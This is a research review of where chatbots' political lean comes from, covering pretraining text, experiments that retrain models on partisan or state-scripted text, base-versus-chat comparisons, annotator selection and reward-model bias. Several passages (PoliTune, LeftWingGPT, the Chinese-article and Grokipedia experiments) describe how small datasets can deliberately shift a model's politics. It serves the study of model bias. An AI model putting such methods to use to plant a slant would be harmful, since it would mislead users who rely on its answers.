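The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88 over seven comparisons. Five of these involved versions of Olmo 3, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.96. The other two involved Falcon 2, at 0.88, and Pythia, at 0.66. Counting each model family once would lower the average to about 0.82. All versions of Olmo 3 leaned in the same direction on each issue, though the base model's stances were weaker.

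This is weaker evidence of cause than it sounds. Each correlation is based on only eight points, one per issue, so the confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The choice of issues also makes a high correlation likely. Support is the left-wing position on four of the policies and the right-wing position on the other four, so any left-leaning source will tend to have positive scores on the first four and negative scores on the rest. Two left-leaning sources will therefore correlate strongly even if neither learned from the other. The correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are. A model with scores of 0.1 and −0.1 would correlate perfectly with a training set that scored 0.8 and −0.8 on the same issues.

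The pretraining sets illustrate the problem, because their stances correlate with one another at 0.93 to 0.997. The closest pair, at 0.997, is RefinedWeb and The Pile, and Falcon 2 was trained only on the first of these. Since Falcon 2 correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.88, its correlation with The Pile must be between 0.83 and 0.92. The method would thus give nearly the same result for a training set that the model had never used.

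In post-training, models may also influence the data. Other chat models wrote many of the answers in Olmo 3's SFT set, so the set's correlation of 0.96 with the resulting model partly reflects the lean of those older models.

Pythia's result is not statistically significant, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93. The Pile, on which Pythia was trained, has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents among the four pretraining sets, yet Pythia had no significant stance on four of the eight issues and slightly favoured stricter migration rules. This result neither confirms the link between text and lean nor counts much against it, because Pythia often failed to give a valid answer and its interval is wide enough to include Falcon 2's 0.88. The pattern of stances in the text can't explain why Pythia differed from Falcon 2, since it was almost identical in their training sets. The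 most likely reason is Pythia's poor answers.

### Experiments that change the text

An experiment can avoid these problems by training copies of one model on different text. Feng, Park and colleagues did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), using two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They continued pretraining six copies of each model, each on a different set of text. The sets were similar in size and contained left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test, which scores social and economic views on separate scales from −10 to 10.

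The models generally moved towards the political leaning of the text they were trained on. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60, and news text by 0.64. Training on more partisan text, or for longer, did not push the model towards the extremes.

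Training text can shift a model's political lean, but Feng and colleagues found it hard to override what a model had already learned. Their results are hard to apply to chatbots. RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, and its test answers came from filling in the missing word in "I … with this statement". Neither model had any post-training, which might have strengthened or erased the effect.

Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of versions of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first set contained news articles scripted by the Chinese government, the second contained other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first by topic and date, and the third was a random sample of Chinese web text. The researchers then gave each version the same kind of post-training in English and asked it 144 questions about China's leaders,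 institutions and political system.

After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about the government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. Since the matched articles covered similar events, the stronger effect of the scripted ones must come from how they described those events. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

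This is good evidence that political slant in pretraining text can survive post-training, but the size of the effect may not transfer to English. Llama 2 was trained on relatively little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles could make up a large part of its training data on Chinese politics. An American model's training data already includes a huge amount of text about abortion or taxes. Favouring a government is also different from leaning left or right.

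Commercial models show the pattern expected from this experiment. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to questions about China, after the answers had been translated into one language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time, but chose it only about half the time on other subjects. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mainly within their borders, models also tended to favour the government more in the local language where the press was less free. These comparisons are only correlations, and Chinese text that the state did not influence could also be more favourable to China than English text.

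### Wikipedia against Grokipedia

For *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. Both sets of articles covered the same 52,304 topics, and the training settings were identical. Earlier research had found that Grokipedia's political content and cited sources were to the right of Wikipedia's.

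The researchers had each model debate simulated users for five turns on propositions from the Political Compass Test, rather than asking for its own opinions. Other language models then judged whether it had accepted the user's argument. Left-wing and right-wing users defended the same positions for different reasons. For example, both might oppose a tax increase, the left-wing user because it burdens workers and the right-wing user because the state is overreaching. The table shows how much more often each model accepted arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing ones, in percentage points after statistical adjustment.

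| Model | No extra training | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.2 | 13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.3 | 8.6 | 0.1 |

Training on Grokipedia removed the advantage of left-wing users in both models. It did not clearly create one for right-wing users, because the remaining gaps of −1.2 and 0.1 points are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The versions trained on Wikipedia also show a smaller gap than the original models, especially for the larger model, so some of the change comes from extra training on encyclopedia articles of any kind. The advantage of left-wing users was lower after training on Grokipedia than after training on Wikipedia, by 14.4 points in the smaller model and 8.5 in the larger.

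A gap in percentage points can also shrink because a model has started to reject nearly everyone's arguments. That can't fully explain the smaller model's result, because the order in which it favored different users also changed. After training on Grokipedia, it was relatively more receptive to right-wing users, especially those on the radical right.

Elbouanani and colleagues changed the training text and found an effect on how models treat the two sides. It is unknown whether the models' own answers to policy questions moved as far. The experiment also provides little evidence about ordinary pretraining. The Qwen3 models had already finished post-training when they were trained on the new articles, and no further training followed to dilute them. Style could also matter, because volunteers wrote one encyclopedia and a language model wrote the other.

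### Whether text can explain differences between chatbots

These experiments make it plausible that pretraining text gives many models a similar mild lean. Pretraining text is much less likely to explain the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini in The Washington Post's test.

The formula for P(left answer) gives a rough idea of how much difference the text could make. The four pretraining sets that Ceron and colleagues studied have between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents per right-leaning one. If all the writers were partisan, a model would give a left-wing answer between 62% and 72% of the time, depending on the set, a difference of 0.43 in log-odds. The calculation leaves out a model's ability to present both sides, which separated Gemini from ChatGPT.

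Developers' choices can change the ratio, though. The counts for Olmo 2, the previous generation, give about 2.8 and 3.1 left-leaning documents per right-leaning one in its two pretraining sets, compared with 1.8 and 1.7 for Olmo 3. If the researchers labelled both generations the same way, Olmo's developer cut the ratio by a third to a half between versions. Commercial developers don't publish their training sets, so the ratios in those sets could vary more than the ratios in open ones.

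Models trained on similar text can also lean differently because of their size. *Large Means Left* (2025) reports that political bias grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers seven models and 14 languages, also reports that larger models were further towards the libertarian left. In 2023, Feng and colleagues found sizable differences between models of the same family and suggested that larger models pick up subtler slants in the text. Alternatively, small models may just guess more, as Gemma 3 1B did. In either case, two companies could train models on the same documents and measure different leans.

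The language of the prompt also affects a model's answers. In the 14-language comparison, English prompts produced the most libertarian-left answers. This is consistent with an influence from training text, since the political mix of writing differs between languages. But the effect of the text is hard to separate from other differences between companies and countries. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies.

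A company could still deliberately use training text to set its model apart, and it might not need much. The smaller Qwen3 model was trained on about 165 million tokens of Grokipedia, less than 0.003% of the amount of text in Olmo 3's pretraining.

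## What changes between the base model and the chat model

When researchers give the same political questions to a base model and to the chat model made from it, they mostly find the base model near the centre and the chat model to the left of it. This difference is hard to interpret because post-training is also what teaches a model to answer questions.

### Base models that could barely take the test

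*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) presents an influential version of the claim that the lean appears late in training. Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. Most of the tests placed the models left of centre. On the Political Compass Test's scales of −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.69 on economic questions and −4.19 on social ones. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored very close to the centre.

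Most of the base models' scores were indistinguishable from those produced by picking answers at random. Base models continue a text, so they may follow a survey question with another question or with something irrelevant. Rozado ended prompts with phrases such as "I select the answer:" to encourage them to answer, but 42% of their responses still contained no usable answer, compared with 11% for the chat models. Without such endings, the share for base models rose to 60%.

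The usable answers weren't reliable either. GPT-3.5 matched each response to one of the test's options, and Rozado checked a sample by hand. The two agreed on 93% of the chat models' responses but only 56% of the base models'. Errors like these pull a score towards the centre whatever the model's lean, and Rozado called the base-model results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive". Rozado added that the lean might come from the pretraining text and become visible only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral.

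*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) reports the same direction of change in a simulated election between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Base models voted for Biden less often than their chat versions did and showed less of a lean in their answers to political questions. The paper concludes that post-training "amplified" the lean, which is a weaker claim than saying post-training created it.

### Three model families before and after

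Aldahoul and colleagues ran a cleaner test on the base and chat versions of three newer models, Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They gave each version the policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 rounds of the Cooperative Election Study. Each version answered every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first. The researchers kept the most common answer to each question and placed the models on the same scale as the survey's respondents.

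On the 2022 scale, the average strong Democrat scores −3.06. The base versions of Falcon and Qwen scored within about a point of the average respondent who leans towards neither party. Llama's base version scored −1.73, between the average weak Democrat and the average strong Democrat. After post-training, all three models scored close to −2.75. On the 2024 questions, the post-trained versions scored between −1.84 and −2.66, and the average strong Democrat scored −2.53.

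A fourth family, Mistral Nemo, had to be dropped because its base version chose whichever option came first on every question. Pooling the two option orders without checking each one separately would have made the model look perfectly balanced.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that most of the lean comes from post-training. A rough calculation shows that this fits Qwen and Falcon well but Llama poorly. We can work out how many liberal and conservative answers each version gave from the percentages and variances they published for the 46 questions of 2022. If an even split counts as zero lean, the base model's share of the final lean is its log-odds of a liberal answer divided by the chat model's.

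| Model family | Liberal answers, base | Liberal answers, chat | Shift to the left, 2022 and 2024 | Share of final lean already in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24 of 45 | 37 of 46 | 3.4 and 3.0 points | 9% |
| Falcon 3 | 24 of 41 | 33 of 42 | 2.9 and 2.4 points | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34 of 46 | 38 of 46 | 1.0 and 1.6 points | 67% |

For Llama, post-training added a net four liberal answers to the 34 that were there before.

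These shares are much less certain than the shifts because they depend on where the scale sets zero. On the 2022 survey scale, where zero is roughly the average respondent, Llama's share is 63%, but Falcon and Qwen have none because their base versions scored slightly to the right of zero. On the 2024 scale, the published range for the chat models puts Llama's share between 13% and 40%. The order of the families is the same each time. Only Llama clearly had a substantial part of its lean before post-training, and the size of that part depends on the survey.

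Aldahoul and colleagues also report that post-training made the models' positions more consistent. They coded each answer as +1 or −1 and found that the variance fell in all three families, from 0.97 to 0.67 in Falcon's case. But the variance of such answers depends only on the share that falls on each side. If a share p is conservative, the variance is 4p(1 − p), so it must fall when a model moves from an even split to 80% liberal. The drop therefore reflects the same leftward shift and doesn't show that the model's views became more coherent.

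The convergence of the three families is more informative. The gap in log-odds between the most and least liberal shrank from 0.91 to 0.26, because post-training pushed Qwen more than twice as far as Llama. An equal push would have left the gap unchanged. Imitation would produce this pattern, since a model trained to copy example answers ends up near those answers wherever it started, and developers often take their examples from one another's models. Rozado suggested in 2024 that ChatGPT's lean might have spread this way, but doubted that this could account for every chat model. The imitation explanation remains a guess, because the evidence covers only three families and a few dozen questions.

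### More balance in the text, less in the choices

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave the same 84 unfinished sentences to the base and chat versions of a smaller Llama model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found what looks like the opposite effect. The base model often took a side, though not always the same one. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but described abortion access as "a right, not a privilege". The chat model described the Medicare proposal neutrally and summarised the arguments on both sides of the abortion debate. On a non-political topic, how to cook a steak, the two versions gave similar advice.

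Tam also measured the models' internal activity along the partisan direction that *The Amplifying Mirror* had identified. Scores on the 84 prompts spanned a range of 1.75 in the base model and only 0.40 in the chat model. Five internal features associated with recognisable party rhetoric, such as attacks on Biden, were occasionally active in the base model but never in the chat model.

These scores measure variation better than they measure lean. Tam located the direction using the chat model's activity and warns against reading the base model's scores as left or right. Even the chat model's scores are misleading about lean, because they average 0.169, on the Republican side, although the text was balanced. About two-thirds of that figure is a constant that comes from the tweets by members of Congress that Tam used for the analysis. Most of the rest comes from a feature that responds to formal,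 numbered lists.

In a further experiment, Tam tested whether the chat model had lost its partisan knowledge or just stopped using it, by strengthening individual features while the models wrote. When Tam strengthened the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the chat model still described what the programmes are designed to do. In the earlier study, however, pushing along the whole partisan direction had changed the chat model's text. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the partisan structure from the output without removing it. The result comes from one model, whose post-training used SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning, and other recipes may work differently.

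The move towards neutrality does appear in other model families. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) showed models 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries and asked whether they supported or opposed each post, were neutral, or were not sure. Neutral answers rose from 3.1% in the base version to 22.1% in the chat version for Gemma 3 12B, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen 2.5 14B. Most of the chat models they tested still supported American Democrats' posts more than Republicans'.

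Tam attributes the left lean in earlier studies to tests that left no room for balance. Aldahoul and colleagues' survey results for the same chat model fit this explanation. On the 2024 questions, which forced a choice, the model was at least slightly more liberal than the average strong Democrat on five of nine issues. So a single model can write even-handed text and still pick mostly liberal options.

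The log-odds formula shows how post-training could produce both. Suppose a base model gives a left-wing answer to a question 50% of the time, a right-wing one 45% and a balanced one 5%. Training that strongly rewards balance might multiply the weight of the balanced answer by e⁵, or about 148. The partisan answers then become rare, at 6% and 5%, but the ratio between them hasn't changed. If training also multiplies the weight of the left-wing answer by e^1.5, or about 4.5, the model gives the balanced answer 73% of the time, the left-wing one 22% and the right-wing one 4%.

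The chat model takes sides far less often than the base model, but it favors the left-wing answer much more strongly when it does. If the balanced option were removed and the other two kept their ratio, the chat model would pick the left-wing answer 83% of the time, compared with 53% for the base model.

Chat models also tend to lean left when they answer real users' questions. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 political questions that people had put to ChatGPT and gave them to five other models. Three further models judged the answers, and all three judgements were usable for 883 questions. Qwen3 32B's answers were 76% neutral, 21% liberal and 3% conservative. Claude Sonnet 4.6's were 80%, 18% and 3%. When either model's answers were not neutral, they were liberal more than 85% of the time. The judges agreed with one another only modestly (a kappa of 0.38), so the exact shares are uncertain.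 But the models did not have to pick a side, so it is hard to attribute the whole lean to the format of questionnaires.

Studies of race and gender have found a similar split. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews evidence that chat models often show less prejudice when a question openly mentions a group, but that prejudice persists in indirect tests, such as one that signals a speaker's race only through African American English. Post-training may teach a model how to respond to questions that look sensitive without changing all the associations behind its other answers.

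### Does post-training create the lean or reveal it?

Rozado's alternative explanation, that training only makes an existing lean visible, could apply to the newer comparisons as well.

The results for Qwen and Falcon count against the simplest version of this objection, which is that base models guess. Suppose Qwen's base model gave the same answers as its chat model, except on some questions where it guessed. It would have to guess on about 89% of the questions to lower the share of liberal answers from 80% to 53%. Guesses should often change when the options are reordered, yet Aldahoul and colleagues found that the three base models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time. If two guesses match half the time, the models could have guessed on at most 30% of the questions, which would lower Qwen's share of liberal answers only to about 71%. The same reasoning rules out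 guessing as the full explanation for Falcon.

Osman and colleagues found another sign that newer base models aren't simply erratic. They worded the multiple-choice question in five ways. Excluding "neutral" and "not sure", answers agreed across wordings 63% to 70% of the time for three base models and 68% to 74% for the chat versions, so post-training improved consistency only slightly.

However, a model can be consistent for reasons unrelated to politics. One that answers "Support" to every proposal will do so in either order, and will score near the centre if the survey mixes liberal and conservative proposals. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) designed a test to account for this habit. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, an established academic survey, and had GPT-4 write a politically opposite version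 of each. They combined the statements with ten instructions, nine of which let the model answer in its own words. They tested 11 models, including four base models and the chat models made from them.

The score, which runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right), is a model's net agreement with right-wing statements minus its net agreement with left-wing ones, divided by two. The chat models were generally further left, although their scores often changed with the wording of the prompt. This is good evidence that chat models don't lean left just because they tend to agree with statements.

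This measure gives weaker evidence about base models. A model that agrees with everything scores exactly zero, because its answers to the original and reversed statements cancel out. This keeps a habit of agreeing from being mistaken for a political lean, but the habit can still hide a real lean. Faulborn and colleagues also had to discard about a third of the responses because their classifier wasn't confident what position the text took.

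A better check is whether a model can express a political position at all. Debevc and colleagues told chat models to answer as members of the libertarian left. The largest Gemma model then gave left-leaning answers to 84% of the economic statements. The smallest stayed at 50%, so we can't infer its politics from its central score. Researchers could run the same test on base models by starting the prompt with a description of a liberal or conservative respondent. If a base model moves readily in both directions and scores near the centre without a description, its central score is evidence of its politics.

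Researchers can also test base models by having them continue a text, which is what they do best. A hidden left lean ought to show up in the continuations. The base model in Tam's study wrote partisan text in both directions, but Tam did not count how often each occurred, and a few examples can't show whether one was more common.

Two results fit the idea that the lean exists before post-training. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, by far the larger of the two models in Aldahoul's test whose names give their size, answered all 46 questions and leaned clearly left. Olmo 3's base model also leaned the same way as its later versions on every issue Ceron and colleagues tested, but less strongly. Perhaps more capable base models show a lean that weaker ones can't express. But Llama and Qwen were also pretrained on different text, so size may not be the reason.

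Post-training may both "create" and "reveal" a political lean. A base model spreads its probability over many kinds of writer, while post-training teaches it to write like one who is polite, well informed and careful not to offend. Suppose such writers produced 20% of the relevant pretraining text and take the left-wing position 80% of the time, while everyone else takes it 47% of the time. The base model will give the left-wing answer 54% of the time. If post-training makes the model write like the first group 95% of the time, that figure rises to 78%. This increase is close to the change in Qwen, and it requires no political examples in post-training.

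In that case, the pretraining text linked a manner to a political leaning, and post-training selected the manner. Neither would have produced the lean alone, so it would make little sense to assign each a percentage of the credit. Rozado raised a similar possibility, that models generalise from cultural norms that aren't explicitly political. The numbers in the example are invented, and the idea needs a direct test. This would mean training a base model only on examples about subjects such as cooking and programming, and seeing whether its political answers move left.

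### How cheaply a lean can be moved

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to that test. The researchers fine-tuned four small chat models on eight datasets, one political and one non-political for each of four tasks such as summarising or classifying text. Each model had two scores, on social and economic questions, which gave 32 comparisons for each type of data. Political text changed the scores significantly in 24 comparisons, and non-political text in 26.

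Any fine-tuning can therefore change a score on this test. The counts don't show how far the scores moved or in which direction, so they neither support nor contradict the idea that neutral training tends to move models left. The models had also already been through post-training, so if learning to behave like an assistant brings out a lean, most of that effect occurred before the experiment.

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, changed a model's political answers by fine-tuning it on only about 100 examples, each of which asked for a favourite sports team and gave a team as the answer. Terry trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 32B to name teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

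Instead, both copies changed in similar ways, with no clear direction. The original model had rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9 with near certainty, but both copies sometimes answered 1. Both also expressed more support for gun rights and for abortion. When Terry asked the copies to explain their unusual answers, their explanations sometimes contradicted the answers or made no sense. The training may have taught the model to voice opinions it had previously declined to give, or it may have made the model less coherent. In either case, a change in political answers after fine-tuning isn't proof that the training data had a political message.

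Training on political material can move a model's politics in a chosen direction. Rozado used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make two versions of GPT-3.5. "LeftWingGPT" was trained on 34,434 pieces of text (7.6 million tokens) and "RightWingGPT" on 31,848 (6.8 million tokens). The text came from political magazines, books and answers that GPT-3.5 had written on request. Each version moved to the intended side on political orientation tests. A third version, "DepolarizingGPT", was trained on material meant to integrate both sides and ended nearer the centre on average.

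Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, shifted models left or right with less data and a single graphics processor. They adjusted only a small part of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using posts from Truth Social for the right and from Democratic-leaning Reddit forums for the left. A larger Llama model filtered the posts and wrote instructions for them. The SFT sets had 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. For DPO, the larger model wrote a preferred and a rejected answer to each instruction, and 2,800 right-leaning or 2,300 left-leaning examples were enough.

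The models moved to the intended side on the Political Compass Test and in GPT-4's ratings of their answers to a handful of questions about politicians and ideology. Training on raw posts without instructions worked less well. This suggests that an opinion affects a chat model's answers more when the training data presents it as an answer than when it is just part of the text. If so, a small amount of post-training data could outweigh a much larger amount of pretraining text.

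These experiments show that post-training can produce a lean as large as the one chatbots have, but not that it did so in any particular chatbot. The method works equally well for the left and the right, so it can't explain why most companies' models ended up on the same side. Rozado cautions against taking the results as evidence that companies instil political views on purpose, since a lean could be an unintended effect of instructions to annotators or of prevailing cultural norms.

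The small experiments can indicate how much political material would matter. At the rates Ceron and colleagues measured, Olmo 3's SFT set would contain about 45,000 left-leaning examples and 7,000 right-leaning ones. The difference is several times the size of the sets that shifted Llama and Mistral, but a great many non-political examples dilute it, and some of the left-leaning examples are probably replies to offensive requests. Olmo's developers could test whether those examples caused any of its lean by removing them and repeating the post-training from the same base model.

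## The people who rate answers, and the reward models built from their ratings

Preference training lets annotators influence a model's politics without writing any of its training text. If most annotators are on the left, they may rate left-leaning answers higher. A reward model trained on their ratings may learn the same preference, and the chat model may then learn to write what the reward model scores highly. Any of these steps could fail. The annotators might not share a political outlook, their politics might not affect their ratings, and a reward model's lean might come from somewhere else.

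### What developers recorded about their annotators

OpenAI surveyed the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT, and 19 replied. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each, and Americans 17%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also reports their gender and ethnicity, but not their party or ideology.

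Only about three of the 19 people (17%) were American, so the fact that young graduates in the United States tend to vote Democratic doesn't show that this group leaned left. American party labels don't describe a Bangladeshi or Filipino contractor, who may combine views on religion, welfare and crime in a way that neither American party does.

OpenAI's earlier annotators were a different group. In an optional survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they reported a range of nationalities but were more likely to be white and American. If annotators' politics mattered a great deal, replacing one group with the other should have changed the resulting models' politics, but the two projects can't test this because the earlier group rated summaries, not a chatbot's answers.

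Anthropic's early annotators were mostly white crowdworkers, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025). Anthropic picked them for their writing skill, expecting good writers to be better judges of which answers were helpful and harmless. Later open datasets record more about the people involved, but not necessarily their politics. PRISM, for example, is a collection of conversations in which people gave feedback to language models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) lists nine personal characteristics that PRISM records, including religion, education and region, but not party. The claim that these groups leaned left is therefore an assumption.

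Annotators also need political answers to rate. About 7% of the prompts used to train OpenAI's reward model had sensitive content, 8% asked for opinionated content and 1% asked for a moral judgment. OpenAI's screening test counted sexual, violent and toxic text as sensitive, as well as political text, so the political share was probably below 7%.

### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

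OpenAI tested candidate annotators before hiring them. Its researchers marked which texts in a sample were sensitive, meaning that the texts could provoke strong negative feelings, and measured how often each candidate agreed with them, both on these labels and on rankings of answers. They also scored the candidates' own replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, and asked which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. The approximate pass marks were 75% agreement and a score of 6. Such tests are common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes agreement with experts as a standard criterion for choosing annotators, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes projects that selected the annotators with the highest agreement as "super raters".

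Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this role "extension", because the annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. A rating that departs from the designers' view is then a mistake, which the designers can overrule. Coyne contrasts this with giving a representative group of annotators some authority over how the model behaves. Choosing those annotators because they agree with the designers would defeat the purpose.

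Hiring annotators based on how often they agree with the developer's researchers can favor one political side even if none of the test questions are about politics. Suppose equal numbers of liberals and conservatives apply, and 60% of the liberals but only 40% of the conservatives agree often enough to pass. The group hired will be 60% liberal. Anyone who later traced the model's political lean to its annotators would have found only the immediate cause, because the developer chose those annotators.

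It is uncertain whether OpenAI's test had this effect. People can recognise that a text about abortion is sensitive whatever they think about abortion. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them, and its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the tested group. So the test doesn't seem to have selected people with unusually uniform tastes, although these figures cover all kinds of tasks and political differences might not show up in them.

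Developers can shape ratings more directly through the instructions they give annotators. OpenAI told its contractors to reward epistemic humility, and its researchers suspected that this was partly why the model hedged too much, even on simple questions with a fairly clear answer. A similar instruction could make a model's political answers more balanced, whatever the annotators' politics.

### Whether liberals and conservatives rate differently

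Sap and colleagues showed in 2022 that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which texts they label as toxic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites this as one of the closest precedents for its hypothesis that stress on annotators can distort their ratings.

For *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,750 YouTube comments on cable news videos about LGBTQ+ topics. One Republican, one Democrat and one independent labelled each comment as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. The labels depended strongly on the annotators' politics, and in 11% of cases all three chose different labels. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each political group's labels, and these classifiers disagreed considerably about new comments. A model can therefore learn its annotators' politics,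 at least if their task is to judge political sentiment.

Raters' politics may matter less when they judge a chatbot's answers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts related to gender. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so some were offensive. After adjustment for country, gender, age and ethnicity, conservatives rated the answers about 27% more emotionally aware and 28% more sensitive than liberals did. Politics made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness.

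The result for helpfulness matters most here, because OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they rated answers for training. The result for toxicity seems to conflict with Sap's, but the two studies used different material. People within each political group also disagreed with one another considerably. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives.

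Some ratings may not express a stable opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite decades of survey research in which people gave very different answers to the same question a few months apart. They expect similar problems when annotators judge abstract qualities such as political neutrality. Annotators with no settled view would contribute less political signal, but their errors might not cancel out, because the inconsistencies in the two datasets the researchers examined ran in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, dropping the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. So a developer's decision about which annotators are reliable can change what the model learns from the same ratings.

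### How large a skew would matter

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain why a reward model that learns from many people still picks up a tendency they share. If raters differ independently around the same preference, their differences average out as the number of ratings grows, but a shift they share in one direction stays in the average. They were writing about stress, but the same reasoning applies to politics.

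Suppose liberals prefer the left-leaning answer 70% of the time and conservatives 30%. A group that is 80% liberal will prefer it 62% of the time. A majority vote among three independent annotators would raise that to about 68%. For InstructGPT, however, most comparisons were each judged by only one contractor.

In the log-odds formula, a 62% preference for the left-leaning answer is enough to move a model from 55% to 90% left-wing answers if the strength of tuning, β, is 4. OpenAI set the penalty for moving away from the starting model at 0.02, which corresponds to a β of 50. At that strength, annotators would need to prefer the left-leaning answer only 51% of the time to produce the same change, and a group that was 52.5% liberal would have that preference.

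That calculation assumes training reaches its ideal solution, which real training doesn't. A 51% preference would also be hard for a reward model to detect in noisy ratings, and OpenAI's final version mixed in some pretraining text, which kept the model closer to its earlier behaviour. Still, the calculation means that a lack of obvious partisanship among annotators isn't enough to rule them out as a cause of the political lean.

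### Reward models with a lean of their own

The idea that human feedback moves models left goes back at least to 2023, when Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared language models' opinions with those of American survey respondents. The base models they tested started further right and moved left after fine-tuning, according to *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024). Those models are now several generations old. Fulay and colleagues also note that training data often rewards helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the shift.

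They therefore tested reward models directly. GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and similar in style and length. Three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the team suspected opinions in the human-labelled data had caused this.

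Their next experiment makes that explanation less certain. They trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets: scientific facts, facts drawn from Wikipedia, questions that tend to elicit false answers from models, and simple facts written by other models. Before training, they removed the political content, which made up at most about 2% of any dataset. They trained three sizes of Pythia on each dataset, and eleven of the twelve resulting reward models leaned left.

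The lean varied by topic. Each number in the table combines the overall effect that Fulay and colleagues estimated with the adjustment for that topic. A negative number means the left-leaning statement scored higher. The two columns use different reward scales, so only the signs and the pattern within each column are comparable.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
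| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Models trained on truthfulness and models trained on human preferences both scored right-leaning statements slightly higher on taxation, though the +0.13 difference is small enough to be noise. On the death penalty, the truthfulness models favoured the right and the preference models favoured the left. Annotators' opinions could have contributed to this split, but the two groups also had different base models.

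The truthfulness training didn't use annotators' political preferences, so a left-leaning reward model isn't proof of left-leaning annotators. To check whether superficial wording could explain the lean, the team trained a much simpler model that only counts short sequences of words. That model reproduced the lean for the facts written by other models but not for the remaining three datasets. Communications of the ACM mentions another possibility, that the language models already associated truth with certain political positions. Pythia was trained on The Pile, which has about 2.5 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones.

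Ordinary preference training could have the same effect, even with annotators split evenly between left and right, if both groups reward accuracy and politeness and the base model associates those qualities with left-leaning text.

The test statements are a weakness of the study. GPT-3.5 wrote both the left-leaning and the right-leaning ones, so the reward models might have scored the left-leaning ones higher because they were more fluent or agreeable. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that generated text can introduce such biases.

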